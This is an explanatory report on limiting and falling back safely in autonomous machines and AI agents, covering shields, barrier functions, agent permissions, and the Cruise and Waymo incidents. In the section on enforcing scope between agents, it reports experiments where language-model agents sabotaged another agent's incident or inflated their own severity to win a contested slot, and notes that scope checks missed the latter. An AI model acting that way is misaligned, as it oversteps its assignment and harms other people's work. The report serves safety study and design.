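A *bounded action* is a limit that stops a machine from carrying out certain actions, whatever it decides. Something outside the machine's decision-making part enforces the limit, such as a physical part, a separate program or a missing permission. Unlike an alarm, which helps only if somebody responds, the limit works even when nobody is watching.

### Fixed limits on force, speed and place

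The simplest limits are physical. A robot arm with a weak motor cannot crush a hand, but it also cannot lift heavy parts. At the hypothetical pumping station, the builders could fit a plate to the river gate to limit its flow to 100 cubic metres an hour instead of 400. That is just enough in a storm, when inflow exceeds pumping by 100 cubic metres an hour. On a dry day with 500 cubic metres in the tank, the low-tank controller would still open the gate, but it would release 250 cubic metres over two and a half hours instead of 400 in one hour.

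The plate needs no sensor or software, so no programming error can defeat it. But it also restricts necessary releases. If half the pumps failed in the storm, the tank would gain 150 cubic metres an hour even with the gate fully open.

A limit on the rate of change gives people time to react. At Cleveland Dam the gate added 275 cubic metres a second to the river within minutes. If it could have added no more than 5 cubic metres a second each minute, the same increase would have taken 55 minutes. Because the fatal error was in the control program, the limit would have to be outside it, for example in the size of the drain that lets the drum sink. But a slow gate may not keep up with a sudden flood, so the dam's owner would have to account for the fastest likely inflow when setting the limit.

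A *geofence* is a boundary on a map that a vehicle's control system will not let it cross. Many drones have geofences around airports. The system has to allow for both position errors and braking distance. A drone that needs 12.5 metres to stop, and whose position reading may be off by 5 metres, has to start braking 17.5 metres from the boundary. A navigation fault as large as DART's would defeat the fence. A geofence also doesn't protect anything inside it, so a robot mower that never leaves the lawn can still run over a hedgehog.

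### Shields

A *shield* is a program that works out which actions could lead the machine to break a written rule, given its current situation, and blocks only those. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute one for a controller that learns.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Its inlet valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second when open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. A check that looked only one second ahead would let the controller open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow before the valve could close. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the tank could gain 6 litres in three seconds and the level has to stay below 100.

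A program finds such limits by treating control as a game against surroundings that always do the worst thing the model allows. The program marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the surroundings could force the machine into a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield permits any action that is certain to keep the machine in unmarked states. For the hot-water tank, the game has 602 states.

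Engineers can place a shield before or after the controller. If it comes before, it gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. If it comes after, it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, so it works even with a controller that has finished training and has no information about the shield. But a controller that trains with its unsafe actions replaced may never learn to avoid them, so the operator has to leave the shield on permanently.

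At the pumping station, a shield could enforce the hard constraint described earlier, that the gate may release only what the pumps cannot handle. Like a runtime monitor, the shield would depend on a reliable level sensor.

Some machines cannot avoid risk entirely. For these, Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the risk of each action:

risk of an action = sum over next states of (probability of that state × lowest achievable chance of a violation from there)

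The shield permits any action whose risk is at or below a threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, it permits the least risky one. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery squares beside lava. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% learned the route early and rarely fell into the lava. An agent without a shield also learned to reach the goal fairly well, but kept falling in throughout training.

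A low limit on the risk of each action does not keep the total risk low. A machine that takes a 1% risk of an accident at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one.

Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that researchers have seldom used shields in practice. Using one requires describing the machine's surroundings in a specialised modelling language, and the tool handles only small sets of states. This is feasible for a single sewage tank, but a company's computer network is too complex to model this way.

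### A barrier for the tank

For machines that change continuously, such as cars and aircraft, engineers can use a *control barrier function*. This is a quantity, h, that is positive while the machine is inside its limit and zero at the edge. For the pumping station's tank, it can be the margin below the working limit:

h = 900 − volume

A rule that the margin must never shrink would protect the limit, but it would also stop the tank from filling at all. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a looser condition that still works. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left:

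rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the machine may approach its limit. With the gate shut, the tank's volume rises with inflow and falls with pumping, so the margin changes at a rate of pumping minus inflow. If α is 0.5 per hour, the condition becomes:

pumping ≥ inflow − 0.5 × (900 − volume)

A filter between the controller and the pumps enforces the minimum pumping rule. If the controller orders less pumping than the rule requires, the filter raises the order to the minimum. In more complex machines, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the controller issued.

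| Volume (m³) | Margin (m³) | Pumping required in dry weather (m³ an hour) | Pumping required in a storm (m³ an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| 700 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 800 | 100 | 150 | 350 |
| 900 | 0 | 200 | 400 |

A limit works only if the machine is physically able to stay within it. The pumps can move 300 cubic metres an hour, which is always enough in dry weather. In a storm, they can just meet the requirement when the tank holds 700 cubic metres, but at 800 they cannot, and the tank keeps filling.

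Relying on the filter can even make the tank overflow sooner. Suppose a controller that saves electricity starts a storm with 500 cubic metres in the tank and pumps only as much as the rule requires. The tank reaches 700 after 1 hour and 23 minutes. From then on it gains 100 cubic metres an hour even with the pumps at full power, so it reaches its limit 3 hours and 23 minutes into the storm. If the pumps had run at full power from the start, the tank would have taken four hours to reach its limit.

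Ames and colleagues handle weak equipment by defining the margin differently. The designer chooses an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and sets h to the smallest margin the machine would reach if it began the manoeuvre now. For the tank, the manoeuvre is to run the pumps at full power until the storm ends:

h = 900 − volume − 100 × hours of storm left

To keep h from falling below zero, the tank must hold 600 cubic metres or less at the start of a three-hour storm, and 100 or less at the start of an eight-hour one. In a storm longer than nine hours, h will fall below zero without the gate, even if the tank starts empty.

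The operator therefore needs to know about the storm in advance. In dry weather the pumps lower the tank by 100 cubic metres an hour, so lowering it from 900 to 600 takes three hours. The Lisbon station's inflow forecast covers only 40 minutes. Without a longer forecast, the operator would have to keep the tank at 600 or below whenever a three-hour storm was possible, leaving a third of the tank's working capacity unused.

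If releases through the gate count along with pumping, the station can meet the condition in a storm however full the tank is. But when the tank held 800 cubic metres, the filter would send 50 cubic metres an hour to the river, even though the tank had room for another hour of rain. If the storm ended within that hour, the release would have been unnecessary. Raising α to 2 would delay the first release until the tank held 850 cubic metres, but it would leave less margin for a slow gate or an inaccurate reading.

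The condition also helps after a small error. If the tank has reached 920 cubic metres, the margin is −20 and the rule requires the station to remove 10 cubic metres an hour more than flows in, which brings the level back down towards the limit. Ames and colleagues describe an experiment in which such filters kept a small wheeled robot in its lane and at a safe distance behind another robot.

### Cooling data centres

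In 2018 Google gave a learning system direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. The servers there run services such as Search and Gmail, so overheating could affect many people who had nothing to do with the cooling.

Google's earlier system only made recommendations. Staff decided whether to follow each one, and the cooling systems used around 40% less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

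Every five minutes, the new system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded low-confidence actions and any that broke the operators' limits. It then sent the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a separate set of limits before carrying it out. Breaking a limit triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state, and operators could return to the ordinary control rules at any time.

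The energy savings, measured against past performance, grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Google had kept the system within a narrower range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This may partly explain why the savings were below the earlier 40%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from such systems are not always comparable and may not indicate what other sites can achieve.

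Luo, Paduraru and colleagues later made a fairer comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They tested a similar learning system at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic, alternating daily between it and the ordinary rules for three months at each site. The learning system used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site, and it kept within its limits about as often as the ordinary rules did.

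Setting those limits was difficult because building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but struggled to list every unacceptable one in advance. The team set 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings such as temperatures. The limits on actions always held, because the program never considered an action that broke them. The program could only predict whether an action would keep readings within their limits, so it added an allowance for uncertainty. With an allowance of 1 degree, for example, an action with a predicted temperature of 11.5 degrees would fail an upper limit of 12 degrees.

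Sometimes the limits on actions conflicted and left the system with no safe action. In that case, it returns control to the building's ordinary rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Some limits on readings were so tight that the ordinary rules broke them too, and the engineers had to revise those limits. The system also saved less energy when the weather was hot and demand was high. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because equipment near full capacity leaves fewer choices. The pumping station has the same difficulty in a storm.

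Google's system was still adjusting cooling in the company's data centres in July 2022, and Google had begun offering a similar service to cloud customers, according to The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022). In 2025 another team reported savings of 14% to 21% from a learning system in a working data centre, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

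Phaidra offers AI systems for data centres with very different amounts of control. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) describes an assistant with read-only access, which can help staff find the cause of a fault but cannot change settings. Phaidra's agents for the cloud company CoreWeave send settings directly to the cooling equipment. Phaidra (2026) says that conventional controllers respond to a surge in computing three to five minutes late, while its agents respond in under ten seconds. Requiring a person to approve each change would remove most of that advantage, so any limits on these agents have to work automatically.

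### Permissions, confirmation and undo

A software agent acts through tools and credentials, so its operator can limit what it does by choosing which ones it gets. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne points out in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that a mistake can do more damage as an agent gains access to more data, tools and identities. An agent that sorts invoices might need to read one mailbox and add rows to one spreadsheet, but it doesn't need permission to delete either. PocketOS would have kept its database if its token for managing web domains had been restricted to that task.

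An agent's permissions are usually broader than its task. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) explains that companies grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments can change every hour. An agent assigned to one software release may hold a role that can cancel every job in the project. The company can narrow this gap with a gateway that compares each of the agent's requests with a record of its current assignment. This works only if the agent cannot edit the record or reach its tools without going through the gateway.

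One safeguard is to cap the number of changes an agent can make each hour. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it. If the agent can delete only ten records an hour, someone has a chance to notice before it deletes a thousand. But a cap does not help when one command can delete everything.

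The operator can require a person's approval for irreversible actions. The approval has to come through a channel the agent cannot use, because an agent can add a word such as "confirm" to its own command. The person also needs to see what the action would affect. For example, a request to delete a storage volume should show that the volume holds customers' reservations.

Requiring approval for every action would take too long. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each approval takes a minute, people would spend about 167 hours a day on approvals. If only 20 of those actions are irreversible, approving only those would take 20 minutes.

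The operator can also make more actions reversible. A storage service might keep deleted data for a week before erasing it, so that staff can undo a mistaken deletion. The agent must not have permission to shorten that week. The agent must also be unable to change or delete backups, and the backups need to be recent. A company that makes a backup every night loses at most a day's data, though its customers may still have to wait while it restores the service.

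A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it cannot undo the disclosure of confidential information. It therefore needs to limit in advance what private data an autonomous system can access and what messages the system can send.

### Enforcing scope between agents

Kanchi tested whether enforcing each agent's assignment would protect other agents' work. In a simulated security team, two copies of the same language model each had one incident to resolve before a deadline, and both needed the same escalation slot. If they followed the proper priorities, both could finish with two rounds to spare. Each agent's role allowed it to change any incident, but its written assignment covered only its own incident. An agent could delay the other by lowering the severity of the other's incident or removing it from the queue.

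The experiments created a temptation to do this by rewarding agents for outperforming each other. In the fully competitive version, the reward was:

reward = 50 + (own score − other agent's score) ÷ 2

An agent that scores 0 while the other scores 100 earns nothing. If it brings the other agent's score down to 0 as well, it earns 50.

Kanchi compared two defences. One was a fixed rule that blocked any action on an incident that did not belong to the agent. The other used a smaller language model to allow or deny each action. Each model tested completed 40 runs without a defence and 40 with each defence.

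| Model | Runs with interference, no defence | Missed deadlines, no defence | Missed deadlines, fixed rule | Missed deadlines, model-based check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both defences blocked all interference with the other agent's incident. The fixed rule was bound to do so, because it refused exactly the actions that Kanchi counted as interference. The fall in missed deadlines is more informative, because it shows that most of the harm came from those actions. With the fixed rule, both agents also resolved their incidents in all 40 runs for every model, compared with 16 runs for Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek without a defence.

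However, an agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident and take the other agent's slot. Neither defence blocked this, because the agent changed only what belonged to it. This happened in a few of the defended runs, and in one of them the other agent missed its deadline. The harm would probably be more common in a busier queue, where a short delay is enough to miss a deadline.

To block this route, a check must cover an action's effects as well as its target. Kanchi suggests stopping an agent from raising its incident's severity above the justified level when this would displace another agent. The check would need to get the justified level from a source the agent does not control. The model-based check did not assess effects in this way. In a separate demonstration, it blocked a change that would have helped the other agent, because the request named that agent's incident.

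Interference also depended on how the prompt presented the options. In a second simulation, about software releases, no agent interfered in the 624 runs in which the prompt did not list the harmful action, although the tool for it was still available. When the prompt listed the action and its payoff and the reward was competitive, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. Leaving an action off the list is easy, but it does not reliably prevent the action. In an early version of the security simulation, GLM-5 interfered in one run out of ten even though the prompt did not list the action.

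Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 runs across both simulations. When they explained why, they usually mentioned harm or fairness rather than their assignment. They might therefore exceed their scope when they see no harm in it, so enforced limits on their actions are still needed.

### The cost in lost usefulness

A limit has little downside when it removes actions the task never needs. If the river gate stays shut in dry weather, the pumping station only takes longer and uses more electricity, and an agent that manages web domains can do its job without deleting databases. In Kanchi's simulation, enforcing the limits even increased the amount of work done, because the blocked actions mainly damaged other work.

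Limiting a machine's actions reduces its usefulness more when the same action can be useful or harmful, as with opening the river gate or letting a research agent use live websites. In such cases, a limit that depends on the situation, such as a shield, preserves more usefulness than a fixed ban, but it needs a model and reliable readings.

Google's approach of starting with a narrow range and widening it later is sensible when the operator can wait for the full benefit. But good results within the narrow range are only weak evidence about what will happen outside it, so each extension needs its own test. Limits that are too tight can also lead people to bypass them. If an agent keeps failing because it lacks a permission, a busy employee may give it an administrator's token, which removes the protection altogether.

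Limiting a machine's actions usually has drawbacks for its operator, while the benefit may go to others. Google gave up some energy savings, but it would also have suffered from an overheated data centre, so it had good reason to be cautious. A company whose agents search other people's websites has less reason to be cautious, because it loses useful results when it restricts the agents, while the websites' owners suffer much of the harm from an intrusion.

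## Stopping and falling back without doing new harm

A *fallback* is what a machine does when it can no longer carry out its task, and the most obvious fallback is to stop. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops does little harm beyond leaving the floor dirty. Stopping is less safe when the surroundings keep changing or when other people need the space the machine occupies.

Stopping a machine can itself cause harm. Sewage keeps arriving after pumps stop, as it did at West Point. A driverless car that halts in a narrow street can block an ambulance, and a robot that breaks down in the only passage through a contaminated building can block its replacement. A *safe state* is a condition in which a machine can remain without endangering anyone. Some machines have no such state, and others can remain in one for only a few hours.

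### The minimal risk condition

For automated vehicles, engineers call the end point of a fallback the *minimal risk condition*. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. The cause might be a mechanical breakdown, a driving system failure, or road or weather conditions outside the system's design limits.

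The right place to stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. In an example from Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might halt immediately. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sorts these manoeuvres into types and sets out principles for choosing between them.

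The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because the risk doesn't have to be minimal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the vehicle only has to be stopped and stable. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), and working papers for those rules use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". A proposal in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (GlobalAutoRegs) calls for the vehicle to end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether in a traffic lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot.

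SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering association, notes that the draft rules did not require a report when a vehicle reached this condition but stopped somewhere unsafe, or when conflicts arose on the way. Both omissions matter because, in San Francisco, a Cruise car injured someone while pulling over and Waymo cars caused trouble by standing still.

### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing an intersection beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian who had entered the crosswalk against the signal stopped in the Nissan's lane, and the Nissan hit her at about 35 kilometres an hour. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. Cruise (2024) later released a technical investigation of the crash by the engineering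 firm Exponent.

The taxi started braking only 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her by braking the moment she landed, but that a human driver probably could not have reacted in time. The fallback happened during the next nine seconds.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi detects a collision but wrongly places it on its side |
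| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its traction control reacts because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The taxi's software located the impact using the objects it had been tracking just before. The lidar sensors supplying this data could not detect most of the pedestrian's body at such close range. They picked up only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it.

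The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was milder, stopping in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position as a place to stop and drove on. The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

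The error that mattered was in locating the pedestrian. After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so better recognition of her as a person would not have changed the taxi's response. Exponent found no broken hardware or software. The taxi stopped a second time only because the trapped pedestrian affected its wheels. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

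Cruise also had a scale of five *degraded states* for malfunctions, based on how well a car could still drive. A car in the third state could pull over to the side of the road, while a car in the fifth had to stop quickly in its lane. The scale was a poor guide to whether a car should keep driving, because a car can be in perfect working order and have a person underneath it.

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath it. He recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, although they would have needed more time to understand the slightly delayed video. Koopman suggests that designers may have favoured pulling over quickly because people had criticised Cruise's cars for blocking traffic.

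A rough calculation supports waiting. Suppose dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. Then moving immediately is better than waiting a minute only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. A designer cannot assume the chance is that low after an unexplained impact with something that isn't a vehicle.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to the company's description of the defect, quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a car might try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was.

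### Waymo's cars in the power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and it does not move until it gets an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and they had worked in smaller outages.

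They worked for the first few hours of this one too. According to Waymo (2026), requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and replies slowed. The company suspended its taxi service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

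The total includes stops for congestion and other ordinary reasons, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for a reply. The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The weakness was that one event caused many cars to send requests for help at once.

Delays grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. For example, if a team can answer 600 requests an hour but receives 900, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, and after one hour a new request has to wait 30 minutes. Each waiting car may also slow the traffic around other cars, which can produce more requests.

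*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire unit heading to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third that was in the way at the substation where the power cut had started. Stalled cars also held up public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

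Waymo's hotline for getting cars out of the way was overloaded as well. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The delays to the ambulance and the fire unit have a clear cause, but the city cautions that its records weren't designed to measure the effects of driverless cars, which are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

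Some of the stalled cars were blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A way of stopping that is acceptable for one car can therefore cause problems when many cars in a fleet do it at once.

Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, and it can mark an area as blacked out so cars there need fewer confirmations. It also says it has given hotline staff more training and set priorities for handling problems. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how large an event its staff could handle.

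The changes also address only some causes of a jam. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that on 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars blocked intersections as a crowd left a fireworks show in San Francisco, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. Marking a blackout would not have helped there. That month, NHTSA told developers that it had found a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

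Whether a car should wait for human help depends on the risks of its situation. Cruise's car should have waited, because a car that has just hit something cannot reliably tell what is underneath it, and moving could make an injury much worse. Waymo's cars waited too long at dark signals, where a car can usually observe the other traffic and take its turn.

### Robots that nobody can retrieve

In a radioactive area, a stopped robot may stay where it is for years because people cannot safely go in to fetch it. Operators have abandoned several robots inside the damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. In April 2015, for example, one got stuck in the containment vessel of reactor 1, and the operators cut its cable and left it there. These robots were remotely operated, so their failures are little evidence of how well machines make decisions on their own, but stopping can be just as permanent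 for an autonomous robot.

In such places the robot's best fallback is to retreat, and it should start before a component fails. If its electronics can withstand 100 units of radiation and the way back will expose it to 20, it has to turn round before it has absorbed 80. It should turn round earlier if the dose readings are uncertain or the route might be blocked. It should also keep enough battery charge for the return, with a similar margin.

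A robot that cannot get out may at least be able to move aside before it shuts down. A wide bay beside a corridor is a better place to break down than a doorway, even if reaching it means ending the job early. A strong enough cable can also be used to pull the robot out, but the cable can catch on debris and become an obstacle itself.

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends defining each task in advance, including how it might fail, and choosing materials that can withstand radiation. According to the paper, harm from such robots is likely to fall mainly on workers. These could include people who have to remove a robot that handles radioactive waste, or do its job by hand because it is blocking the way.

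### ADRAS-J's retreat

In June 2024 Astroscale's satellite ADRAS-J was flying around a discarded rocket stage to photograph it for a later mission to remove the stage from orbit. About a third of the way round, the satellite detected an unexpected problem with its orientation relative to the stage. It aborted the manoeuvre without waiting for a command and moved away.

Astroscale had prepared several types of abort for different positions and directions of travel, because a move that is safe on one side of the rocket stage could cause a collision on the other. When an orientation problem triggered an abort, the satellite retreated undamaged, and engineers identified the cause. In July it approached again and completed two fly-arounds. On a later approach it came within about 15 metres of the stage before another orientation problem triggered an abort, and it again retreated safely.

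These accounts come from the company, but the successful flights in July support its statement that the first abort did no damage. DART's collision avoidance, by contrast, failed because it used the same false position data as its guidance.

Retreating was also an easier choice for ADRAS-J than for a car in traffic, because it had empty space to retreat into, nobody was nearby, and the rocket stage didn't depend on it. An unnecessary abort would have used only time and some fuel, so its designers could reasonably make it retreat at the first sign of trouble. A car that pulled off the road just as readily would keep creating new hazards.

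### How to choose a fallback

The harm from a fallback has two parts:

expected harm = harm on the way there + harm per hour once there × hours until someone takes over

Cruise's car did almost all of its harm on the way to its final stop, while Waymo's cars did most of theirs after stopping, and that harm grew the longer they waited. ADRAS-J did almost no harm before or after it stopped. Harm doesn't always build up at a steady rate during the wait. For example, a tank with its pumps off does no damage until it overflows.

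A designer can start by listing all the states the machine could still reach after a fault, including ones nobody would choose, such as a station with no power. If a car has lost its steering, for example, the list should not include pulling over.

For each stopped or fallback state, the designer works out who would be exposed, to what, and for how long. This includes people outside the operator's control, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. The length of exposure depends on how quickly help can arrive during the kind of event that causes the fault, when help may be much slower than on an ordinary day. If many machines could fail together, the designer has to do the same analysis for all of them at once.

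A system must not choose its fallback response using data from the sensor that failed. Cruise's car selected its response using tracking data from sensors that could barely detect the pedestrian. A safer rule would have treated an impact of uncertain location as frontal, because staying still after a side impact usually does much less harm than driving on after a frontal one. The fallback manoeuvre and the backup controllers described earlier must not depend on the failed sensor either. For example, a machine that has lost track of its position cannot safely navigate to a parking spot.

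The method also works for software. If a company halts an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may be in neither. The agent could instead finish the current batch or undo it, then stop. But if the agent is deleting the wrong records, finishing the batch would add to the damage, so the company should halt it at once and restore the data from a copy the agent cannot reach.

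### A fallback for the pumping station

Suppose the controller at the hypothetical pumping station fails when the tank holds 500 cubic metres, and a repair crew needs three hours to arrive. The table compares three fallbacks, assuming the river gate passes up to 400 cubic metres an hour when fully open.

| Fallback | After three hours of dry weather | After three hours of storm | Who is exposed |
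|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps off, gate shut | 100 m³ has overflowed | 700 m³ has overflowed | People near the station |
| Pumps off, gate open | 1,100 m³ has gone into the river | 1,200 m³ has gone into the river | People and wildlife downstream |
| Pumps at full power, gate shut | No spill, 200 m³ in the tank | No spill, 800 m³ in the tank | Nobody in the first three hours |

Switching everything off is the worst choice for the neighbours, and running the pumps at full power is the best of the three. But even full power isn't enough if the tank is already nearly full. If it held 850 cubic metres at the start of a storm, it would overflow after an hour and a half and spill 150 cubic metres by the time the crew arrived. If the gate opened at the 900 cubic metre limit and released only the excess, 250 cubic metres would go into the river and the tank would not overflow. The operator has to decide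 in advance whether releasing that water is an acceptable way to prevent the overflow, and warn people downstream before the gate opens.

The pumps also cannot run at full power indefinitely. In dry weather they would empty a half-full tank in five hours, and running dry could then damage them. The fallback therefore needs to detect a low level as well as a high one.

The main level sensor may be the part that failed. If its reading is stuck at 50 cubic metres, a rule that protects the pumps from running dry will switch them off even in a storm. If it is stuck at 950, the fallback will open the gate for no reason. Two float switches with their own wiring could do these jobs without the main sensor, with one near the bottom to stop the pumps and one at the limit to open the gate. Staff would have to test them regularly, because independent floats can fail too, as they did at West Point.

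In dry weather the station can also run for a while without measuring the level. Running the pumps at full power for 40 minutes in every hour removes 200 cubic metres, which matches the normal inflow and keeps the level about the same. In a storm the pumps have to run continuously, and the controller can estimate the level from the last trusted reading. But small errors in the assumed inflow add up. If the inflow is 440 cubic metres an hour instead of 400, a tank estimated to hold 800 cubic metres after three hours will hold 920, so the upper float is still necessary.

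The best option is unavailable during a power cut because the pumps cannot run. In a storm, the half-full tank reaches its limit after an hour. With the gate shut, 700 cubic metres would overflow before the crew arrived. If a float could open the gate using a battery or a counterweight, 800 cubic metres would go into the river instead. A generator that started within 20 minutes would prevent any release before the crew arrived, but the tank would be at or near its limit by then. If the generator took an hour to start, 200 cubic metres would still go into the river.

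The three-hour estimate may be too low. A storm that cuts the power to one station may well cut it to others, and they may all depend on the same crew. If the crew reaches the first station after three hours and then needs an hour for each, it reaches the fifth after seven. With its gate shut, the fifth station would spill 2,300 cubic metres, more than three times the amount in the original calculation.

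## What European law requires and who is liable

People who live downstream of a pumping station have no say in how its owner sets up the controller. Safety law gives them some protection by setting requirements a machine must meet before anyone may sell or use it. Liability law determines who pays if the machine harms them anyway.

### The defined task and movement space

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers most powered equipment with linked moving parts, from circular saws to robots. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, and a company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

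One of the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Regulation comes close to banning deviation. Under section 1.2.1, if a machine has "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some degree of autonomy, its control system must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

| Duty | Machines it applies to | What the manufacturer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Self-evolving machines | Data on the decisions of safety software, kept for one year |
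| Correction | Self-evolving machines | A way to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe |
| Separation | Autonomous mobile machines | An enclosed zone with protection around its edge, sensors that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or both |
| Supervision | Autonomous mobile machines, where relevant | A remote link through which a supervisor receives alerts and can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position |

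An autonomous mobile machine must not be able to operate while its supervisory function is off. The supervisor's commands may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. But the supervisor does not have to watch all the time, and the Regulation doesn't specify how many machines one person may supervise. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) notes that the Regulation leaves staffing to other rules, technical standards or the user instructions. A manufacturer could therefore comply while using a supervision arrangement like Waymo's, in which too many cars needed help at once.

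The supervision rule also creates a problem when a robot loses its connection, because the robot may have to stop in a doorway. Under a separate requirement, a lost connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, so the manufacturer has to plan where and how the robot stops.

Some of section 1.2.1 applies to every control system, including those that never learn. Hardware faults and errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. The machine and its operators must not be able to change its settings in a dangerous way, even while it is learning.

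If a machine uses self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, such as detecting people, an independent body must assess that function before the machine goes on sale.

### Who defines the task

Mahler agrees that limiting what a robot can do is crucial for safety, but doubts that the rule will be easy to apply. The manufacturer must set the limits, but the user often decides what the robot does and where. Those decisions change from day to day, and a software update or a new arm may require wider limits. Mahler expects technical standards to settle these questions.

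A manufacturer can set outer limits and let the user choose within them. For example, it could restrict a hospital delivery robot to loads under 20 kilograms and to corridors the hospital has mapped, and staff could then choose each delivery. This works better for movement than for tasks, because tasks often lack the clear boundaries of a map.

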